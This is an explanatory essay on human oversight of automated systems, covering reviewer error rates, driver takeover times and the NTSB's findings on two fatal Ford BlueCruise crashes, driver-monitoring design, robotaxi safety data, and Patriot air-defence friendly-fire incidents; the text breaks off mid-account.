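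The share of errors a reviewer catches, *c*, is usually lower in the conditions where the system makes more errors. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, 500 of them in fog, and makes 100 errors, 60 of them in fog. The fog also obscures the reviewer's view, so the reviewer catches 90% of errors in clear conditions but only 20% in fog.

| Conditions | Cases | Machine errors | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
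| Clear | 9,500 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Fog | 500 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 48 | 52 |

The reviewer leaves an error rate of 0.52% instead of 0.1%. An ordinary test of the reviewer could easily miss this. If the testers planted errors evenly across all cases, only 5% would be in fog, and the reviewer would catch 86.5% of them. The testers would then estimate a remaining error rate of about 0.14%, when the true rate is nearly four times as high. Testers should therefore plant errors where the machine makes them.

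Experiments often have the machine err at random, so its errors are no more likely on hard problems than on easy ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of automated advice on steering ships, made errors more common on harder problems, which its researchers considered highly plausible in real use. A reviewer with a different source of evidence, such as radar in fog, would add more protection than a more attentive reviewer with only the same evidence as the machine.

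### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and skipping a check is often sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute and an error that gets through creates 480 minutes of work. If the error rate is 1% and the reviewer catches 90% of errors, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 480, or 4.3 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. If the error rate is 0.1%, the check saves less than half a minute on average, so it takes more time than it saves.

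In some tasks a person should not intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. They keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. The manual still tells them to "closely monitor the catapult sequence", so they must watch the computer even while they rely on it to fly.

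Hindsight also makes reliance look worse than it was. A person who accepts 1,000 correct outputs and then a wrong one looks careless, but accepting them all may have been the best policy given what the person knew. Investigators should ask how much checking was worthwhile before the outcome was known, and whether the person did that much. They can't answer this by counting only the cases that ended badly.

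But this defence does not apply to the flight simulation. Participants with alternating software caught many more faults, and their tracking and fuel management were no worse. The constant group could apparently have checked more without hurting their performance on the other tasks. The defence also assumes that people check more where the machine is weak. In the fog example, 12% of the outputs are wrong, so a check saves 0.12 × 0.2 × 480, or 11.5 minutes. In clear conditions a check saves about 1.8 minutes, which still justifies the minute it takes but is only about a sixth of the saving in fog. A reviewer without time to check everything should therefore start with the cases in fog.

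### Rejecting correct output

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an airliner in 1988. In the example of 10,000 cases with 100 errors, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors corrects 90 of them. If the reviewer also overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs, that adds 198 errors, and the total rises from 100 to 208. This reviewer reduces the total only by overruling fewer than one in 110 correct outputs.

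People often underestimate the reliability of imperfect machines, according to research reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. One explanation is that they expect a machine to be perfect and overreact when it makes a mistake. Distrust is sometimes right, though. The article also cites work suggesting that people can do worse with an aid that is correct less than about 70 to 75% of the time than with no aid.

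It is unclear how often people make the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice, but the counts suggest that this figure is much too high. It includes 229 rejections by cadets in 516 trials, and 516 is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. About half of the 516, or 258, would have had correct advice. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 trials, yet they had been right 77% of the time in practice. Most of the "rejections" were probably cadets keeping an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

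### What restores checking

Showing people an automated system's failures is one of the better-supported ways to get them to check it again. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), participants who experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training later examined more of the evidence before accepting its advice, though still not all of it. Airports do something similar on the job. They insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, and tell the screeners afterwards.

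Planted failures can also be used to measure a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer finds 20 of 60, the measured rate is about a third, and the true rate is probably between 23% and 46%. The software must remove each planted failure before anybody acts on it. That is easy with a queue of documents, but a company should not plant steering errors in a car on a public road. It can test drivers and pilots in a simulator instead.

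Asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer counters anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared designs that made people think first, including this one, with designs that only explained the AI's advice. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to think first, but they liked the most effective designs least. Judging first takes time and requires a person who can do the task unaided. It also only partly solves the problem, because participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer first and some still switched to a wrong one.

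Regular manual work is the obvious remedy for fading skill. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched one task between manual and automatic control every ten minutes, and found no lasting loss of performance when people took the task back. The result supports frequent practice but doesn't show how much is enough, because each group had only six people and little skill can fade in ten minutes. Practice should include the rare conditions that will require people to take over, such as misleading instruments and several alarms at once.

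Rotating staff limits the decline that comes with time on watch. Half-hour shifts may still be too long for someone with several tasks, since the gap in the flight simulation appeared after about 20 minutes. The person taking over also doesn't know the current situation, so shifts should overlap, as they did for the plant operators Bainbridge described.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for other parts of the job. An organisation that measures reviewers by the number of cases they clear will probably get fast approvals, even if its policy requires careful review.

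A second reviewer, often added after a serious error, may not catch what the first one misses. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced the wrong actions but not the missed events. In theory, two reviewers who each independently catch a third of the errors would reduce a 1% error rate to 0.44%, compared with 0.67% for one reviewer. To make the checks more independent, the second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict or, at the start, the machine's, and should if possible have a different source of evidence.

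## Driving: whether the driver can take over in time

A driver who takes over from an automated system has to notice that something is wrong or hear an alert, look up, understand the scene, choose what to do, and then brake or steer. All of this has to happen before the car reaches the hazard:

*t*(notice) + *t*(look) + *t*(understand) + *t*(choose) + *t*(brake or steer) ≤ *d*/*v*

Here *d* is the distance at which the hazard comes into view and *v* is the car's speed.

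For a stopped vehicle, the last term is easy to work out. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which it would cover in *v*/(2*a*) seconds at full speed. The driver's time budget for the first four steps is therefore

*d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*).

Suppose a stopped car comes into view 150 metres ahead on a dry road, where hard braking slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the approaching car would reach it in 5 seconds. Braking to a stop takes about 64 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at full speed, so the driver has 2.9 seconds to take over and start braking. At half that speed, the driver has 8.9 seconds. Swerving can take less time than stopping, but the driver then has to check that the next lane is free.

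### How long drivers take

Most research on takeovers concerns Level 3 systems, which ask the driver to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

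A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 takeover cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably company test drivers, whose job was to watch for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

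The table gives some of the results Liang and colleagues collected. The first three rows come from one study, the next two from a second and the last from a third.

| Drivers and situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Younger, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Younger, phone conversation, heavy traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
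| Younger, reading, no urgency | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Older, reading, no urgency | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |
| All ages, watching a video, alert by light, sound and vibration | 1.95 s | 1.07 s |

In the first study, heavy traffic added almost a second to takeover time, while a phone conversation added much less. A driver on a crowded road has more to take in before acting.

Average takeover times are a bad basis for design because some drivers take much longer than average. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. If the older readers' times followed a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, about 8% of them would not have made a deliberate input after 7 seconds, and about 1% would not have done so after 10. After that first input, they would still have to complete the manoeuvre.

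For this reason the review recommends a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Across the studies that proposed a budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so more time is not always better. They also take over more slowly when they have more time. In one study, average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one. A fast takeover may therefore mean the driver is under pressure, and people who have to hurry tend to overreact.

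### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

Drivers can grab the wheel before they know what to do. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed across situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The time drivers take to make a deliberate input does vary with the situation, so a test that measures only the time until their hands return to the wheel will make a difficult takeover look like an easy one.

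A driver who is looking at the road when a hazard appears may still respond too late. In a driving-simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds before a collision, just as drivers looked up from a task inside the car. After looking at the task for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After looking at it for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. These drivers were steering the car, so they had more reason to keep track of the traffic than a driver supervising an automated system.

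In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable driving system on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the system did not brake. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object, as it had dealt with everything else.

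That experiment had no takeover request, so it is closer to partial automation than most of the research. Drivers notice a request in a fraction of a second, but noticing a silent failure can take longer than all the other steps together, because the driver has to work out from the road alone that the car is not going to act. The Tesla crashes in glare and dust that NHTSA is investigating were silent failures. The average of 2.72 seconds after a request is therefore a poor guide to how a Level 2 driver will cope.

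### The ten-second rule

In Europe, Japan and other countries that apply UN Regulation 157, Level 3 cars must give the driver time to take over. The regulation covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, originally at up to 60 km/h and since 2023 at up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. The request must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded at least 10 seconds after the request, or sooner if the car has a severe fault, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

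Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel during a takeover request ends the automation only if the car can confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. The system must also check throughout the journey that the driver is still available, using signs such as blinking and head movement.

At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the gentle rate, or 524 metres in all. The system can plan that far ahead for the end of a motorway, which is on its map, but not for a lorry that sheds its load 100 metres ahead. The driver's ten seconds are useful only if the car can handle such emergencies alone, so the regulation requires it to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, including while it waits for the driver to take over.

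The rule doesn't help when the system fails to detect that it has reached a limit, because it then issues no takeover request. The rule can also leave a car stopped in its lane on a fast road, where other vehicles may hit it. Two Fords hit stationary vehicles on such roads in early 2024. The amended regulation does let a suitably equipped car change lanes to reach a safer place.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

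BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, which Ford calls Blue Zones, as long as they watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, reconstructed two fatal crashes involving 2022 Mustang Mach-E cars. The figures below come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), except for the time budgets, which use the formula above and assume hard braking.

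| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Sight line to the stopped vehicle | 1,300 feet, or 12 s | At least 524 feet, or 5 s |
| Driver's time budget | 9.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
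| Braking or swerving by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

### San Antonio

The Ford's driver was heading home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk. A woman driving ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. The Ford hit it at full speed and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

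He had ample time. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent a total of 1 second looking at the road, and no single glance was long enough to tell that the Honda was not moving.

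The car's driver monitoring system used a camera on the steering column to follow the driver's gaze. It was set to alert him after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and it had done so 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. But any 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the last 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

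The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction resulting from overreliance on the automation. The link to overreliance is an inference, because people also look at maps when they steer by hand, but it is a reasonable one. A driver steering by hand who looks away for most of half a minute will probably drift out of the lane, and several on-road studies have found that drivers look away for longer when partial automation is on.

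### Philadelphia

A week later a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a stretch of roadworks, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around both cars and hit the barriers further on. The Ford then struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out.

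The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the five seconds before impact. But a single picture its camera took two seconds before impact shows her forearms on the wheel and her left hand around a dark object that looks like a phone.

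Investigators tested whether the system could have missed a phone by having another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. The camera sat below the phone and pointed at his face, so it could not capture what was between his eyes and the road.

Speed mattered more here than in San Antonio. The curve and crest of the road allowed a clear view of at least 524 feet, which is about 5 seconds at the driver's speed of 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. After subtracting the time for hard braking, she had 2.8 seconds to react, and would have had 6.5 seconds at the limit. Drivers who have just been asked to take over need about 2.8 seconds on average, and she received no such request.

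She may have had even less time to react, because the Genesis could have blocked her view of the Elantra for part of it. The car's records cover only the last two seconds before impact, so nobody knows when the Genesis changed lanes. The NTSB still judged that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the Elantra and at least begin to avoid it.

### Why the cars did not brake

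Both cars' systems worked as designed. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stopped vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because at long range the software can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason on a motorway can also cause a crash. The choice is defensible, but the owner's manual did not mention this limitation.

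Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. It brakes only when the combined camera and radar data give the highest confidence that the object is a hazard. In Philadelphia the sensors tracked the Genesis until 1.8 seconds before impact, then detected nothing ahead for more than a second. They detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act on it.

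Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night. At the time, official US tests of emergency braking with a stopped car ahead went up to 25 mph, and those of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of them, but Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, so a driver who missed one had only the collision warning and emergency braking as backup, and the official tests covered neither at those speeds.

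A US rule issued in 2024 will close part of this gap. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle without the driver's help at up to 62 mph, day or night, and at least begin to brake for one at up to 90 mph. NTSB calculated that a car braking just early enough to stop from 62 mph could have slowed from 74 mph to about 39 mph before hitting the obstacle in San Antonio. According to a study of US crash data, that lower impact speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%.

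### What driver monitoring measures

The oldest method of monitoring drivers measures torque, the small turning force that a hand puts on the wheel. It is cheap and works in the dark, but it can't detect whether the driver is paying attention. Drivers can satisfy it with an occasional tug or a weight hung on the wheel. It can also miss a light grip. Before the 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, Tesla's system had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds in 37 minutes of use. Even when a system requires hands on the wheel, drivers often ignore the requirement. In one study on public roads, they triggered the first warning every 3.2 miles on average.

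Cameras that track the eyes and head come closer to measuring attention, but they have trouble with sunglasses and poor light, and they show where the driver is looking, not what the driver has taken in. The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes also revealed two design flaws. If a system counts only unbroken glances away from the road, a driver can pass by repeatedly looking down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2, which means watching the road 4% of the time. A camera that sees only the face also cannot distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

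Adding up glances over a longer period deals with the first of these problems. Euro NCAP requires this for its top ratings. The table compares Euro NCAP's requirements with Ford's system, using NTSB's descriptions of both.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP, for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at a total of 10 s within 30 s |
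| What restarts the count of short looks | Does not apply (0.2 s restarts the count for long looks) | 2 s of looking at the road |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds would have exceeded the 10-second limit. It is less clear that another alert would have saved anyone, because he had already received two in half a minute and went back to the screen after both. Repeated alerts are evidence that the driver is not supervising, and a better design would respond to them, for instance by slowing the car or disabling hands-free driving for the rest of the trip.

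European law has required a camera-based distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warning must work whether or not the automation is on. The United States has no equivalent requirement. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a test that checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the wheel can fool it. Carmakers don't have to act on the result, though a bad rating may reduce their sales.

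None of these methods would necessarily have detected that the Philadelphia driver was drunk. Ford designed its camera system to detect only distraction. Its separate drowsiness monitor relies on variations in steering, so it is useless when the car steers itself. In 2021 Congress ordered a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology against drunk driving, but NHTSA has missed the deadline.

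### What NTSB asked for and how Ford replied

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone, and repeats its alerts often enough to keep drivers' eyes on the road. It asked Ford to install such monitoring in its new cars without waiting for a rule, to stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and to tie the system's speed more closely to the speed limit. It wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for all Level 2 systems, including a maximum speed that reflects what the whole system can handle. Other recommendations concern crash data.

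NTSB (2026) requested answers within 90 days in letters dated 14 April 2026. Ford had already responded publicly on the day of the hearing. According to a Reuters report by Shepardson, the company pointed out that one of the two drivers was drunk and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said both crashes would still have happened with the updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA said it had three open investigations of BlueCruise.

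Ford's point about alcohol is fair, since a drunk driver at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone might well have killed someone in an ordinary car. But it does not apply to San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk. Ford also improved on earlier systems by monitoring the driver's eyes and limiting hands-free driving to mapped motorways, as NTSB had been urging other companies to do since 2017. Yet two people defeated these safeguards within eight days, one of them apparently without trying, which is a reason to doubt that a modest improvement will be enough.

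### The investigation of Comma's add-on device

Some drivers buy partial automation separately from the car. Comma, a small US company, sells a $999 device that sticks to the windscreen and steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's own electronics. It works with more than 350 car models, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. The device monitors the driver with a camera. Its software, openpilot, is open source, so anyone can change it.

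On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai's openpilot that covers about 30,000 devices. The five crashes under investigation killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The crashes resemble the BlueCruise ones, with cars running into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. In one crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 apparently hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its lights flashing, and two people in the Toyota's back seat died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

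The evidence against Comma is still thin. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that a device that was switched on was not necessarily in control, and that the steering and braking may have come from different systems. On some models openpilot only steers, and the car's own cruise control does the braking. Comma's website warns that a stationary vehicle in the lane can affect performance. Ford's manual gave less warning about its cruise control.

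Even so, an add-on makes every part of the supervisor's job harder. Nobody can assume that a test result for one combination of device, car and software version holds for the other 349 models. If an owner installs modified software, the limits Comma published and the monitoring it designed may no longer apply. A regulator can order a carmaker to change its cars, but it is much less clear whom to order when volunteers wrote the software.

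### Keeping the driver engaged

Giving the driver something to do can make takeovers more reliable. Some Level 2 systems share the steering, so the driver can nudge the wheel without switching the system off. The car then holds its lane less precisely, and research that the NTSB cites found that drivers stay more engaged, probably because they can feel that their steering is needed. Smoother systems can make drivers supervise less well. In another study, drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without a break than with an older one from the same maker.

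Shared steering needs hands on the wheel, so carmakers would have to give up the hands-free driving they charge for. On present evidence, this would reduce safety only slightly. IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models with partial automation to similar ones with only crash-avoidance features, and found no reduction in crashes from the automation. Those cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better.

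Keeping drivers engaged does not always prevent a crash. In the test-track experiment, more than a quarter of drivers hit the object even though their eyes were on it and their hands were on the wheel. Monitoring and shared steering can reduce the number of drivers who are looking elsewhere, but they do less for a driver who is watching and trusts the car to brake.

### Limiting where and how fast the system runs

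Manufacturers can also prevent software from running where it has not been shown to work. This safeguard does not depend on the driver's memory or mood. A limit by road type would have prevented the Key Largo crash, where Autopilot was running on a county road that its manual excluded. But both BlueCruise crashes happened inside Blue Zones. Ford had defined these zones by features such as lane width, curvature and the quality of its maps, which have little to do with whether the car can stop for a stationary vehicle.

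Limits on hands-free driving have to include speed. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, yet hands-free driving was available up to 80. Capping hands-free use at 65 would have removed the mismatch with almost no engineering work, though the sensors might still have failed to recognise a stationary vehicle. Drivers would object to travelling at 65 where the limit is 70, and slow cars in fast traffic carry some risk, but drivers could still go faster by driving manually.

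Tying the speed to the posted limit is more flexible, but whether it works depends on how far drivers can exceed the limit and whether the system has the correct one. BlueCruise has an optional function that reads speed limits and lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above them. With it on, the Ford in Philadelphia could still have been doing 65 mph in the roadworks, and the driver's time budget would have risen only from 2.8 to 3.4 seconds. A cap at the posted limit would have given her 6.5 seconds. The function would also have had to read the temporary signs correctly, because the car's map had the old limit of 55 mph.

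For Level 2 systems already on the road, limits of this kind are the best available measure, because a company can often add them by software update and a tester can check them in an afternoon. They do not help a driver who is not watching the road. In San Antonio, for example, the Ford was only about 5 mph over the speed limit, and the driver had more than nine seconds to respond.

### Removing the driver

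The third strategy is to stop relying on people for anything urgent, because they are poor supervisors. A Level 4 car has to handle every situation in its service area or bring itself to a safe stop. This removes the handover, so the calculation at the start of this section no longer applies. The best evidence so far is encouraging.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers had an interest in the result, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because people do not report every crash. But errors in the estimates alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

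These figures do not show whether the cars are deadlier than human drivers. By the calculation given earlier, it would take about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier, and the study covered a fifth of that. Waymo's total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025. The figures also cover only one company, which expanded slowly in cities it had mapped in detail and used lidar and radar as well as cameras.

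Other companies have to produce their own evidence. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, whose automated cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to avoid objects in the road. The agency counted 16 crashes and one injury in a fleet of about 200 cars. Reuters' *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026) reports that the agency saw signs of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Without the number of miles Avride's cars drove, no one can calculate a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

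Driverless cars also have remote human support. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked road, it can request help from a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a route while the car continues to control itself. This works when the car is stationary or has time to wait. It cannot catch a silent failure, because the car requests help only when its software detects a problem. Remote help is also too slow for an emergency, since a car can travel 30 metres in each second that the video and the answer take to arrive.

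Requests for help also tend to come all at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four assistants would be busy at any moment. If a problem affects the whole fleet and each car sends a request every five minutes, the same service needs 100. A version of this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. The surge in requests caused delays, and cars stood in the road and added to the congestion.

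The safe stop can also go wrong. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, as it was designed to do after one, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have been safer, but on a motorway at night that could have been more dangerous than pulling over. A company that removes the driver therefore has to test its fallback under different conditions, as it would test the driving itself. It also has to rehearse with its remote staff what happens when all its cars in a district fail at once.

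## Weapons: deciding what the operator must confirm

A car that detects that its sensors may be unreliable can usually slow down and stop, but an air-defence crew has no equally safe option, because holding fire may let a real missile through and firing may kill friendly forces or civilians. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the system may do alone and what a person must confirm. The US military has decided this differently for two similar systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and both have shot down the wrong aircraft.

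### How an engagement runs

A radar detects an object, and the computer follows it as a "track", a moving symbol with a position, height and speed. An engagement then has four steps:

1. Classification: working out what the object is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
2. Identification: working out whose it is and whether it is hostile.
3. Decision: applying the rules of engagement and choosing whether to fire.
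4. Firing: launching an interceptor, which the operator can still abort in flight.

Identification relies heavily on a system called IFF (Identification Friend or Foe). The battery or ship sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but an aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy or a friend with broken equipment.

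The table, based on a comparison by Kahn and colleagues, shows how the work is divided in each mode. On an Aegis ship, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew switches on.

| Patriot mode | Nearest Aegis setting | What the system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Detects and follows tracks | Identifies each track and decides whether to fire |
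| Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Also labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile | Checks the labels and decides whether to fire |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Also picks out and ranks the threats | Orders each shot |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Also fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can stop an engagement |

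In semi-automatic mode, the computer labels the track before the operator considers a shot, so the operator has to check the label too.

### Similar systems under different rules

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave very little time for decisions. The Navy preferred to rely on people. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to have other aircraft look at a silent contact.

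Under the same manual, the crew had to assume that a silent contact was an enemy if time was short, so relying on people did not mean holding fire when in doubt.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The mode was not designed for crowded skies. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, found in early studies that it was too "brittle" for use against aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

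That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army left the war confident in automatic mode, then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army conceded in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' skill at tracking other aircraft.

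### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They interrogated it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

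The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. The RAF's board of inquiry found several things that had gone wrong before the symbol appeared:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them.
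- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had no codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft also used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a limited view of the airspace.
- The crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

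The IFF check also gave the crew less reassurance than it seemed to. The software had already used a missing reply as one sign of a missile, so when the crew got no reply, they were largely repeating the same test.

US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

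### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, as Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing*. The pilot mistook the radar for part of an enemy battery and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

As a safeguard, commanders had meanwhile allowed batteries to stay in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crew should prepare.

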